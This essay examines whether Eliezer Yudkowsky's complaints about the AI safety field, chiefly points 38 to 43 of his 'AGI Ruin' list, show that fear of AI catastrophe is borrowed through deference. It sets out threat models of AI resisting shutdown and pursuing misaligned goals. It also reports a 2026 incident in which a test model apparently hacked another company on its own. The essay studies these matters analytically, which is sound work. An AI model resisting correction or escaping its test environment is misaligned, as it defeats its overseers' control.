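# Do AI pessimists' complaints about their own field show that belief in AI catastrophe is borrowed?

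## The list, its author and the charge of deference

Some people who study artificial intelligence think it will very probably kill everyone if companies keep building it the way they do now. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He, MIRI's president Nate Soares and a few others at or close to the institute are the pessimists in this dispute. They are part of a much larger safety field of researchers, funders and organisers who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, most of whom think catastrophe is less likely than the pessimists do. The pessimists have long been unhappy with that field, and one of their complaints is that almost nobody else could have come up with the arguments for catastrophe unaided. Critics who already suspected that fear of AI spreads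 through trust in a few prominent thinkers can take this complaint as an admission that it does.

The institute's first aim was nearly the opposite of its present one. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had decided that getting such a system to share humane values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. Between 2006 and 2012 he wrote many blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and the discussion site LessWrong grew out of them. Several years of mathematical research followed. By 2020 MIRI's leaders no longer expected their own work, or anyone else's, to pay off in time, and since 2023 the institute has put much of its effort into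 warning the public and policymakers. It now wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that if researchers build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

The problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the goals and behaviour its makers intend. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes alignment techniques as ways to steer the goals, drives and values of future systems well enough that they don't kill everyone on Earth. It also quotes a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky said it was obvious that humanity would not solve the problem "or even try very hard".

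Yudkowsky set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (the List), which he posted on LessWrong in June 2022. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do.) The List is oddly disorganised for such an influential document. In the preamble, he admits that he had tried several times to write a well-organised version and failed, because readers have different ideas of why AI would be survivable and each wants a different point answered first. He published what he calls a "poorly organized list of individual rants" because he thought the alternative was publishing nothing.

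Yudkowsky's list has 43 numbered points. In the first nine, he argues that people will have to solve alignment for systems strong enough to be dangerous, and cannot rely on weak, safe ones instead. Points 10 to 36 are technical, and the last seven concern the safety field. He assumes orthogonality and instrumental convergence throughout. Orthogonality is the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and protect itself. He tells readers who don't already see why these are true to find another introduction.

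He sets a lower standard for success than his tone suggests. He would accept an AI that could carry out one enormous engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think alignment is impossible. He writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He claims that nobody is on course to do it without the textbook, in time and on the first attempt that counts.

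### Four of the arguments

Engineers mostly learn by fixing designs that fail. According to point 3, this stops working once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Yudkowsky's examples include a system smart enough to get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to put together the ingredients of a nanotechnological weapon. He grants that weaker systems can teach researchers a great deal beforehand, but the lessons then have to carry over to a dangerous system on what he calls the "first critical try". With unlimited retries, he thinks, people would work out within a century which ideas were sound. Whether the lessons carry over depends largely on how closely the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, and he expects the resemblance to be poor. A weak system never has a real option of overpowering its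 makers, so researchers can't observe what it would do with one.

Developers train an AI by adjusting it to do better on a "loss function", a formula that measures how far its outputs fall short of what they want. Point 16 concerns inner misalignment, the possibility that a system does very well on this formula and still ends up pursuing something else. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for how well they passed on their genes, yet it produced people who do not aim at that and who took up contraception once they had the technology. He calls this the only case we know about, so the evidence is a sample of one. He also argues more generally that a search for systems that score well will probably find some that merely score well before it finds one that holds the intended goal. An obvious reply is that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure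 that adjusts a neural network, differs from natural selection in ways that matter. He anticipated that reply and attributed it to rationalisation, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks the differences are real.

In point 21 Yudkowsky says that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that a system's abilities can keep working in situations unlike those of training when its good behaviour does not. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects it. There is something like one right answer to what the world is like, and correcting its errors moves the system towards that answer. Training does not correct goals in this way, because a system with a strange goal can predict as well as any other and pass every test its trainers run. The strangeness shows only in circumstances they did not test. Humans are again the example, since their minds evolved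 in the ancestral environment but turned out to be able to reach the Moon, and by then they were no longer much attached to genetic fitness.

An AI is corrigible if it is willing to let people correct it, including by switching it off. Yudkowsky argues in point 23 that any system that reasons from goals to actions tends to resist this. In his example, a machine sent for coffee has a reason to resist being switched off because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". The machine doesn't have to fear death to reason this way, and the same reasoning applies to nearly any errand. MIRI's researchers tried to give such a machine a reason to accept being switched off, but they could not find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without also trying to cause it. In the next point, Yudkowsky compares the task to teaching a system arithmetic until it has grasped the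 general pattern, then getting it to say that 222 plus 222 is 555 as a special case. The exception might hold on the sums used in training, but he expects it to fail on new ones.

The four points depend on one another. Suppose training leaves an AI with a goal that is slightly off, and the error stays hidden until the AI is very capable. When its makers try to correct it, it will have both a reason to stop them and the means, and if it succeeds they get no second attempt. Someone who rejects one step can escape the conclusion, or at least its near-certainty. For instance, if dangerous tendencies show up early and in survivable forms, developers will know more before the first critical try. Some have already shown up. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says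 more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Researchers survived that incident and could study it, but Yudkowsky doubts that the fixes they devise would hold in a much stronger system, and the incident doesn't settle that question.

### How far the rest of the field agrees

Yudkowsky's own estimate is close to certainty. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a 2025 newspaper profile, opens with the reporter recalling that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5%. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* reports that in an interview published in October 2026, Soares put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50% but said he did not think it inevitable. He has not paid into his retirement account for ten years. Outside MIRI, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given a figure as high as 99.99%.

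That last figure comes from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a round-up of what insiders call p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most of the other numbers in it are far lower. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk has said around 20%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a long-standing sceptic, says that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, recently said 10% to 20%, though MIRI quotes him as putting the risk above 50% in April 2024. Hinton told an interviewer that anyone who gives such numbers is making a wild guess, and the change in his own estimate lends some support to that.

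The numbers also measure different things. Some people mean extinction by "doom", others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control, and many give no date. The clearest comparison is probably between Soares and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, because both estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. In September 2026 Hubinger put it at more than 10%, and said that his company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Soares said more than 50%. Both gave only a minimum, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than 40 percentage points. Still, Hubinger works full time on the problem, says openly that nobody has solved it, and gave a much lower minimum.

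Others at Anthropic also take the danger seriously. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his colleague Samuel Marks as saying that developers there believe AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If Marks is right, this fits poorly with the idea that junior staff pick up their worry from senior staff. But this is one insider's impression, and some senior staff may have joined because they were already worried.

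For a broader group than the safety field there is a survey from May and June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked a standing panel of AI experts how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances by 2030:

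| Catastrophe happens by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Rapid" here describes a world in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. That is well short of extinction, so the same experts' figures for AI killing everyone should be no higher than these and are presumably lower. Expressed as odds, a 10% chance is nine to one against, and Yudkowsky's 99.5% is 199 to one in favour.

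People who accept that the danger is real also disagree about what to do and how to talk about it. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who favour a moderate, cautious approach that keeps them on speaking terms with industry and government. The reviewer thinks both camps honestly believe what they say.

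### Why the complaints look like evidence

To defer here means to hold a belief because someone else holds it, rather than because of one's own assessment of the reasons. The charge of deference is that high estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have spread mainly this way, through trust in prominent pessimists. If so, a large number of worried people may add little evidence beyond what the few they trust have already supplied. The suspicion also exists inside the field. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, published a case against deferring to Yudkowsky in the same month as the List.

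The spread of estimates is evidence against the simplest version of the charge. If people in the safety field had copied their numbers from Yudkowsky, their estimates would be close to his, and most are not. The spread doesn't rule out a subtler version, in which someone borrows his belief that the danger is serious, lowers his figure to, say, 15% out of modesty or a wish to sound reasonable, and never examines an argument.

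In the closing points of the List, Yudkowsky complains that nobody but him had managed to write such a document. If the people who now worry about AI could not have found the arguments themselves, they presumably got them from somebody, and there are few candidates. The remark is more striking coming from Yudkowsky, because he wants the world to act on his warning and so has every reason to claim that many thinkers reached it separately, yet he claims nearly the reverse. Admissions against interest usually deserve some extra credit, but this one also flatters him, since it makes him the only one who could do the work.

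Learning an argument from someone is different from believing its conclusion on that person's word. The complaints could be evidence of borrowed belief, or only of arguments that are hard to come up with, or of something else, such as how Yudkowsky judges other people's thinking.

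## What the complaints say

Yudkowsky's longest run of complaints is at the end of the List, in points 38 to 43. He makes several different claims there, and some could be true while others are false. The tone is angry, and a reader can easily come away with only the impression that nobody but Yudkowsky understands the danger.

The central passage is point 41 of *AGI Ruin*. Reading the document, Yudkowsky writes, cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher, roughly someone who can do new foundational work on the problem. That takes the ability to "spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you", and anyone who has it is "a peer of its author". He adds that apparently nobody did write it, although he had been busy with other things for about five years. He concludes that humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that". With the neighbouring points, this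 makes six claims:

| Claim | Point | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else wrote such a list before June 2022 | 41 | An earlier document that covers the same ground |
| Nobody else could have written one | 41 | Someone who had the knowledge but spent the time on other work |
| Writing it unprompted makes a person Yudkowsky's peer | 41 | Equally good foundational work by someone who could not have written it |
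| Yudkowsky worked the arguments out from "the null string", meaning from no input | 39 | Earlier writers who gave him the arguments |
| People who waited for someone to persuade them are unlikely to do core work | 39 | Core work by people who came to the subject that way |
| The safety field cannot tell real progress from noise | 38 | A record of the field picking out results that held up |

None of these complaints is about why people expect AI catastrophe. Treating them as evidence of deference requires an inference, which is easier to make from some complaints than from others.

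### From "nobody did" to "nobody could"

Yudkowsky moves very quickly from the first claim to the second. His main evidence that nobody else could have written the List is that nobody had. He allows for one other explanation, that somebody in the field had all the knowledge but didn't try because they couldn't write comprehensibly. He says he isn't particularly hopeful about this and counts it among the possible miracles.

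There is a more ordinary explanation. He says he delayed because he had other things to do, and presumably so did everybody else. One commenter under the List named Soares and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, among the people who could have written it but thought they had better uses for their time. If the commenter is right about Soares, the claim that there is only one such person is false even within MIRI. Hubinger disputed even the first claim, arguing that he or one of three other researchers, including Christiano, had already written about every core technical idea in the List.

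Yudkowsky's failed attempts at a well-organised version also show that the inference is weak. Anyone who applied his test in 2021 would have concluded that he couldn't write the List either. The absence of a document is weak evidence about who could write it, especially when the document is long, thankless and hard to organise.

Readers asked why he had not challenged other people to write such a list, if he wanted to show that they couldn't. He answered on 19 June 2022, in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, that he didn't really believe in tests of that kind, because other people could build many tests around things they found easy and he would fail them. His answer is sensible, and it counts against point 41, because writing the List unprompted is also a test that he built around something he turned out to be able to do.

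Yudkowsky then set a test anyway. He was spending an afternoon on a list of principles for corrigible AI, as part of an online novel, and he invited readers to write a better list before he published his. As far as he knew, he had invented all but two principles of this kind. One reader, who said he was not a good writer, posted fifteen brief items after about forty minutes' work, and someone replied that it was the best list so far. The reader said he would happily agree that Yudkowsky was much better than anyone else at writing fiction about alignment, but he took the actual claim to be that nobody else had invented such principles or could. Christiano expected that judging the result would be a matter of taste, and he thought the same of the claim about the List.

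The exercise couldn't have settled much. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been publishing on corrigibility for years, so a list from 2022 cannot show what its writer would have thought of without them. But a remark he made when setting the exercise helps explain the complaint. He said he would not find it very hopeful to learn that somebody else had been first to publish an idea such as "low impact" (that an AI should change the world as little as its task allows). Ideas at that level, he wrote, had always seemed easy to propose and hard to make work in time. So he mainly wanted people who would keep finding the next problem after the easy idea failed, rather than credit.

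### The null string and the people who needed persuading

Yudkowsky writes in point 39 that he "figured this stuff out using the null string as input". In programming, the null string is text with no characters in it, so he is claiming that he got there without anyone telling him. A reader objected in the comments that this didn't fit Yudkowsky's own published account of his early years. The objection is fair, since he began by trying to speed AI up and changed his mind only later.

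Yudkowsky amended the claim. He replied that the string was a nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs, and that he had also had all sorts of empirical inputs, including other people's observations. He named five people who could count as having told him the subject was important to look at: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the science writer Ed Regis, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and the transhumanist philosopher Max More. He maintained that they hadn't argued him out of anything.

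The amended version is easier to believe. In it, other people pointed Yudkowsky towards the subject and he found the difficulties by himself, which would still be a considerable achievement. But then he differs only in degree from the people he is complaining about, since they all needed to be told where to look and the others also needed to be told what was there.

He writes that he expects little real alignment research from this second group, who had been "waiting for somebody else to input a persuasive argument" before they took the problem seriously. This is a prediction about research, though it sounds like contempt for borrowed belief. He thinks the work requires the ability to notice lethal difficulties unprompted. He calls that ability opaque to him and doesn't know how to train it into others, but he guesses that it has something to do with "security mindset", the habit of looking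 for ways a system could fail.

He doesn't discuss whether these people were right to accept the argument. Taken literally, his words describe people who changed their minds when they heard a reason, whereas the charge of deference is that they changed their minds because of who was speaking. Point 39 also talks about "arguing" people into "noticing" difficulties, which suggests he thinks they did come to see something. But an argument can seem persuasive largely because an impressive person is making it, and a speaker is badly placed to tell when this has happened to his audience. So point 39 gives the charge little support but doesn't refute it.

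### A field that cannot judge its own work

A critic would do better with point 38. Yudkowsky writes there that the safety field lacks a "recognition function", a way to recognize real progress if it took place, and that a billion dollars put into the field would produce mostly noise. He blames the way the field selects its members. He thinks almost all of them came to work on problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that they have little reason to try something harder and fail as long as that work gets funded.

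Point 40 extends this to money and talent. Paying established geniuses from other fields $5 million apiece would not work, he argues, because they would probably not know where the real difficulties are. The funders couldn't tell good work from bad either unless he stood over their shoulders and evaluated everything, and he lacks the stamina. (He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially those in their twenties, have a better chance than a random person.)

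If he is right about all this, and people in the field cannot tell good alignment research from bad, then perhaps they also cannot tell a good argument for catastrophe from a bad one, and those who accept his arguments are taking his word for it. This is probably the best case for the charge that the closing points can support. But seeing a flaw in a plan is usually easier than seeing that a plan would work, so people who are hopeless at the second could still be competent at the first, and the arguments for catastrophe are mostly about flaws.

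The other weakness is that the premise depends on Yudkowsky's own judgment. He thinks the field can't recognise progress largely because it values work he considers useless. A critic who thinks he is badly wrong about AI has no obvious reason to trust him on this. The critic could reply that Yudkowsky is still a good judge of his colleagues, but would need evidence besides the complaint itself.

### Which way the deference runs

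Of the six points, only point 42 has a passage that is plainly about deference. Yudkowsky says that humanity has no plan for surviving AI, and that every proposed plan fails as soon as he points out its flaws. Most organisations have no plan, he says, because he hasn't taken the time to yell at them personally. His complaint is that they don't listen to him. Although the remark about yelling makes it sound as if people depend on him to tell them what to think, he goes on to imagine himself as the angel on their shoulder, pleading with them and getting only "continued noncompliance".

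He also writes that few organisations even realise they ought to produce a pretend plan good enough to fool effective altruists "too 'modest' to trust their own judgments" about what look like gaping holes in the beliefs of serious-looking people. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that funds a good deal of AI safety work. Modesty here means giving one's own opinion little weight beside those of people who seem better qualified.

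The people in this passage notice something wrong, then talk themselves out of it because people with more standing appear satisfied. The deference Yudkowsky complains about therefore leaves them less worried than their own judgement would have. For the charge of deference to hold, people who would otherwise have been calmer would have to be deferring to prominent pessimists.

This is one sarcastic sentence with no names or examples, so it is poor evidence of how common the habit is. The habit could also raise people's estimates as well as lower them. Someone who distrusts their own judgement and thinks Yudkowsky looks more serious than his opponents could become nearly certain of doom by deferring to him. He doesn't consider this case, but if he is right that the field is full of modest people, a critic can fairly ask why they would be modest only towards optimists.

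Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* he makes related complaints about people who wait for authority. In point 3 he says that a scientific education leaves most people unprepared to work on a puzzle without a scholarly authority to supervise them. In point 43 he says that in a world that survives, the key people look for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to others, let alone to "one tired guy with health problems". In point 41 he is certain that some of his own analysis is mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction. He thinks that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list, which implies that his peer would be someone who could correct him.

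He comes closest to complaining that people agree without understanding when he writes about nodding. In point 41 he contrasts writing the document with the ability to read it and "nod along". When a commenter told him that insulting potential allies was counterproductive, he replied that he had spent years being politer, with the result that "people nod along and go on living their lives". Someone who nods along may be taking his word for it, or may have followed every step and then gone back to work, as people do with plenty of conclusions they accept. His objection in that reply is that the agreement changed nothing. He does not say anywhere in points 38 to 43 that people accept his conclusion of doom without understanding the reasons for it.

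Another of Yudkowsky's comments is more useful to a critic, because it bears more directly on the independence of the field's opinions than anything in the six points does. He invited Hubinger to list difficulties that the List had left out, and offered bonus points for any that Yudkowsky himself had not invented. He said that most people may not realise "how much of this entire field is myself wearing various trenchcoats". If this is true, some ideas that appear to have several independent sources have only one, and agreement among the people who hold them is weaker confirmation. But the comment is a boast about who invented the ideas, and a person can get an idea from Yudkowsky and then check it.

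### Other complaints from MIRI

Yudkowsky despaired of the field before he published the List. In early September 2021 he took questions in an online chat from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous, and MIRI published an edited transcript that November. When one guest asked how he felt about the growth of the safety community, he said "Very grim." He thought almost everybody was turning away from the hard central problems and doing work that would predictably be no use for superintelligence. He said he learned nothing from the papers that he could not have said before anyone wrote them, and that more money would only produce more low-quality work.

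This is close to the claim Yudkowsky made nine months later in point 38, and he gave much the same explanation, that people like projects they know will succeed and lead to a paper. He didn't claim in the chat that he had started from no input, or that nobody else could have produced his arguments. He also made an exception for Christiano, who was trying to have foundational ideas. Yudkowsky thought those ideas were all wrong, but said that with ten more people like Christiano "something might go right", which suggests he wasn't mainly looking for agreement. He also praised Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, for work on a path to something important, though he expected it to come too late.

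The way he ran the chat suggests he was at least aware that people might echo him. He told the guests at the start to post thoughts they were actually thinking, not things they wondered how he would answer. They did argue with him, saying that an AI's designers would probably catch it manipulating people early on, and that he was underrating what the field could achieve by solving many small problems. Steve Omohundro, a researcher who let MIRI use his name, agreed with most of his specific points but was much more optimistic.

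One guest did ask Yudkowsky for more direction on where to focus. He replied by asking what other people were supposed to do about alignment research when he wasn't sure what to try himself. The guest was deferring to him in a way, but about what to work on, and may have had good reasons of their own for thinking the work urgent. Yudkowsky had also picked the guests, so the exchange doesn't show what the wider field is like.

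Soares published his own complaint, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, on 12 July 2022, the month after the List. He went through about a dozen approaches and asked whether each addressed what he calls the sharp left turn. This is his name for the failure in point 21 when it happens suddenly, as a system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training. He concluded that the large majority of the field, weighted by hours of work, was not trying to solve the problem he expected to kill everyone. He thought the problem was normally hard, not extraordinarily hard, but that very few people were working on it, and he predicted "death by problem not assailed".

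Of the six claims, this complaint is closest to the one about progress in point 38, but it concerns where people put their effort more than whether they can judge results. It also slightly resembles point 39. Owen Cotton-Barratt had proposed training AI systems to be truthful, and Soares wanted to know whether he thought truthfulness would survive the sharp left turn better than other goals. Soares had heard him bring this up only when explicitly prompted, during an in-person argument, and took that as a bad sign. Soares did not say that only he or Yudkowsky could have produced the arguments. He also credited several people with attacking the real problem, including the independent researcher John Wentworth, whose key hypothesis he didn't believe.

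Soares mostly describes people who have heard MIRI's argument and don't accept it. In one of his dialogues, an imagined opponent tells him that he seems awfully confident about the sharp left turn. Elsewhere he grants that a critic may not believe the problem is real, and says he would like to hear why. He compares people who hope that somewhat clever training will be enough to people walking into razor blades. If these researchers took their views from MIRI, he would have had much less to complain about. But this evidence is secondhand. Soares invented most of the dialogues, warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the proposals, and checked only a few of his descriptions with the people he was describing.

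He also wished the field were less uniform. He wrote that if there were a hundred largely unrelated research programmes, each of which would solve the problem if it worked, he would think the odds might be good, even if he expected each one to fail.

One commenter under the List did clearly urge deference to Yudkowsky. Koen Holtman, a researcher, had written there that he ranked his own informed guesses about future AI far above Yudkowsky's. The commenter asked why he would rate himself so far above someone who had spent decades in the field, and compared him to people who reject vaccines. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI who helped edit Soares's post, sided with Holtman on the principle. He said it was good for alignment researchers to feel free to trust their own technical intuitions over those of a more senior researcher, and that the field wouldn't advance much unless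 most people at least tried to build their own models.

MIRI has since taken its case to a much larger public, most of whom will never work through the technical arguments. In a forum exchange in 2025, Duncan Sabien, who works at the institute, agreed that anyone who feels equipped to look at the arguments doesn't need an appeal to consensus. His advice to everyone else was "if you are going to defer, defer reasonably". He didn't think it reasonable to dismiss Yudkowsky merely because some experts think he has no standing to speak. Sabien was advising people on whom to trust and made none of the six claims, but he assumed that part of MIRI's audience will form its view of AI catastrophe by trusting somebody.

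## Producing an argument and understanding one

Somebody who agrees with Yudkowsky about AI may simply have taken his word for it. They may be able to repeat one of his arguments, or to rebuild it, or they may have thought of it before they ever heard of him. The differences are easiest to see in a single argument, such as the one in point 23 about the machine that can't bring the coffee if it is dead:

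| State | Someone in this state |
|---|---|
| Accepting on trust | believes that an advanced AI would resist shutdown because Yudkowsky, or another person they respect, thinks so |
| Restating | can repeat the coffee example and its conclusion |
| Reconstructing | can work out from the machine's goal why it would resist, and what a machine with a different goal would do |
| Originating | reached the argument without anyone showing it to them or prompting them towards it |

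The difference between restating an argument and reconstructing it shows when the case changes. Suppose a machine's only goal concerns the next second, and its owner plans to switch it off tomorrow. It gains nothing by resisting, because the argument that machines resist shutdown depends on the machine having a goal that the shutdown would interfere with. People who can reconstruct the argument will see this, while those who can only restate it will probably answer that the machine resists anyway, since that is the conclusion they learned.

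Accepting on trust is about why a person believes something, while restating, reconstructing and originating are about what the person can do with an argument, with or without trust. One person may reconstruct the argument perfectly and reject it. Another may reconstruct it just as well but have already believed the conclusion for years out of respect for Yudkowsky, and might go on believing it if the argument were refuted. A poor restatement doesn't prove that a belief is borrowed, either. Adults can often follow a complicated explanation and feel sure they know how the thing works, then find that they can't repeat the explanation, although they would recognise it among several similar ones.

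The charge of deference is that people accept the argument for AI catastrophe on trust, whereas point 41 concerns whether they could have originated it. Someone who couldn't have originated an argument may still understand it in the ordinary sense, so anyone who uses point 41 as evidence for the charge has to show that these people lack that understanding too.

### Deleting what you know

Yudkowsky wrote about borrowed knowledge in *Truly Part of You* (2007), long before the List. He suggested that people test what they think they know by asking whether they could regenerate it if they forgot it. In one of his examples, a person who believes that light is waves because a physicist said so could recover the forgotten belief only by asking a physicist again. He compared this to a program that stores "seven plus six is thirteen" as a bare fact and, if the entry is deleted, can't recover it until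 a human types it in.

He is more concerned with what happens when circumstances change than with forgetting. A shepherd keeps count of his flock by dropping a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and taking one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who doesn't see why this works won't know what to do after dropping in an extra pebble by accident. Similarly, someone who has only memorized that two plus four equals six can't work out two plus five.

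He writes that "the deeper the deletion, the stricter the test", and applies this to Pythagoras's theorem. The theorem says that in a right-angled triangle, the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest. If he lost every proof but kept the theorem, he thinks he could prove it again. If he lost the theorem too, he would first have to notice that there was something to prove, which he is less willing to claim he could do. But he thinks that if someone gave him a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 3 and 4, and told him that the third side could be calculated, he could calculate it from the rest of his mathematics. One way is to fit four copies of the triangle into the corners of a square with sides of 7. The square has an area of 49 and each triangle has an area of 6, which leaves a tilted square with an area of 25 in the middle. Each side of the tilted square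 is the longest side of one of the triangles, so that side is 5.

The deepest deletion he considers removes the idea of mathematical proof itself. Somebody must have invented it, and he asks, without answering, whether he would notice something equally new and important if he saw it.

Even without the theorem, he allows himself the hint that the length can be calculated. He therefore knows there is something to find, and learning that is a large part of most discoveries.

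The test is also a thought experiment that nobody can really run on themselves. One reader of the essay described solving a polynomial equation for a daughter, many years after learning algebra, and arriving at the quadratic formula without having seen where the work was heading. The reader couldn't tell how much faint memories had helped. Another reader pointed out that nobody can derive the word for "desk" in a foreign language, so failing the test isn't always a fault. The case for AI catastrophe includes some facts of this kind, such as what a particular model did during a safety test, which nearly everyone has to learn from somebody else.

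### How deep point 41 goes

When Yudkowsky requires people to write the List unprompted, he in effect deletes the arguments, the conclusions and the knowledge that there is a subject to write about. Ordinary understanding of the List requires something much closer to his mildest deletion, in which a person remembers the claim that a capable AI would resist shutdown but forgets the reason and has to work it out again.

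The two standards also differ in how they treat a person's past. In 2007 Yudkowsky was asking what a person could do now. He took it for granted that many good thoughts come from outside, and wanted his readers to make sure they could also produce those thoughts themselves. Point 41 is partly about what a person has already done. Somebody who learned every argument from Yudkowsky, and could now rebuild each of them from very little, does very well by the 2007 standard but still hasn't written the List unprompted, and nobody who has read it since it came out in June 2022 can do so now.

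Nobody could rediscover what they know if enough of it were deleted. *Understanding your understanding* (2010), a LessWrong post, sorts understanding into levels, from students who are only guessing the teacher's password to people who would rediscover what they know, for the right reasons, after losing it. One reader doubted that anyone could reach the top level for everything, and didn't expect to invent mathematics and physics if they started as a caveman. The reply was that the test becomes useless beyond a certain point, because people need some knowledge to rebuild the rest, but that how much a person could recover, and from how deep a deletion, is still a fair description of what they know. On that view, people differ by degree. Yudkowsky conceded that his null string was only nearly empty, so he doesn't pass the deepest version of the test either.

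He sets the bar so high because point 41 describes the people he thinks can do core research, who have to notice difficulties that nobody has found yet, without being prompted. Being able to originate arguments is plainly useful for that job, though some researchers at Google DeepMind think people can make progress without having originated these ones. The ability matters much less for someone who already has the arguments and wants to know whether they are sound.

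### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers have tried to say what understanding why something is true requires beyond knowing that it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but seems to understand very little. Another common example is a young child whose father tells him that faulty wiring burned down their house. In a sense, the child knows why the house burned down, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire and couldn't say whether a different fault would have done the same.

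Alison Hills argued in 2016 that understanding why something is true requires grasping the connection between that truth and the reason for it. People who grasp the connection have it under their control, so they can follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the conclusion when given the reason. They can also do these things in similar cases that nobody has explained to them. Hills does not include coming up with the original explanation among these abilities.

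Not everyone accepts that understanding is more than knowledge. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, argues that it is, and describes the question as one of the most debated in this part of philosophy. The answer hardly matters here, because if understanding were only a richer kind of knowledge, people could presumably get more of it from others, and originating an argument would be even less necessary for understanding it.

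The AI researcher François Chollet writes that to really understand a concept, "you have to 'invent' it yourself in some capacity" (quoted in Willison, 2025), though "in some capacity" weakens the requirement. Chollet is objecting to passive learning, and he thinks people have to build and debug their own mental models. A person can do that with someone else's idea, and Yudkowsky recommended something close to this in 2007.

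A proof makes the difference between these abilities easy to see. Suppose a student has memorised the usual proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. The proof starts by assuming that it is a fraction, a/b, in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even. Therefore a is even too, which means a = 2c for some whole number c. Substituting 2c for a gives b² = 2c², so b is also even. But a and b can't both be even if the fraction is in lowest terms, so there is no such fraction.

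A student who understands the proof can adapt it to the square root of 3 by replacing "even" with "divisible by 3". The proof has to fail for 4, since the square root of 4 is 2, but a student who has only memorised the words may carry on and conclude that 2 is not a fraction. The step from "4 divides a²" to "4 divides a" is wrong, because 4 divides 2² but not 2. The same step fails for 8, which divides 4² but not 4. The conclusion is still true for 8, so the student has to repair the proof. One way is to notice that a must be even, write a = 2c again, and get c² = 2b², which the original proof has already ruled out.

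A student who can do all this understands the proof by Hills's standard, though probably few such students could have invented it. But the last repair involves finding a step that nobody had shown them. Reconstructing an argument becomes more like originating one as the new case gets further from the old one, and Yudkowsky could fairly say that he is interested in people who can handle cases far from the original.

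Christiano's response to the List is a good example of the same ability. Point 16 uses human evolution to argue that training may leave an AI with the wrong goals. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published within weeks of the List, Christiano calls natural selection a weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape an AI's training. He uses animal breeding as the analogy instead. If humans had been bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have both qualities, at least across the present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and smartest humans continuously ran the breeding, he finds it plausible that the process would break down only far beyond current human abilities.

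He may be wrong about that, since breeding selects on outward behaviour and point 16 is about what can lie behind it. But he has taken an argument he met in somebody else's document, changed one part and followed the consequences to a different and more tentative conclusion. Nobody does that by deferring. (He isn't an example of someone who can *only* reconstruct, because he does original work on the same problems.)

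### Huxley, Darwin and Wallace

The history of natural selection more clearly separates originating an idea from understanding it, because two people originated this one and some very able colleagues did not. Thomas Henry Huxley was one of those colleagues. In *On the Reception of the Origin of Species* (1887), he recalls that in the 1850s he didn't believe anyone had shown that species change. He had studied the French naturalist Lamarck attentively and argued the question at length with his friend Herbert Spencer, a thorough evolutionist, but Spencer couldn't persuade him. Huxley thought the evidence was insufficient and that nobody had proposed a cause that could produce such change.

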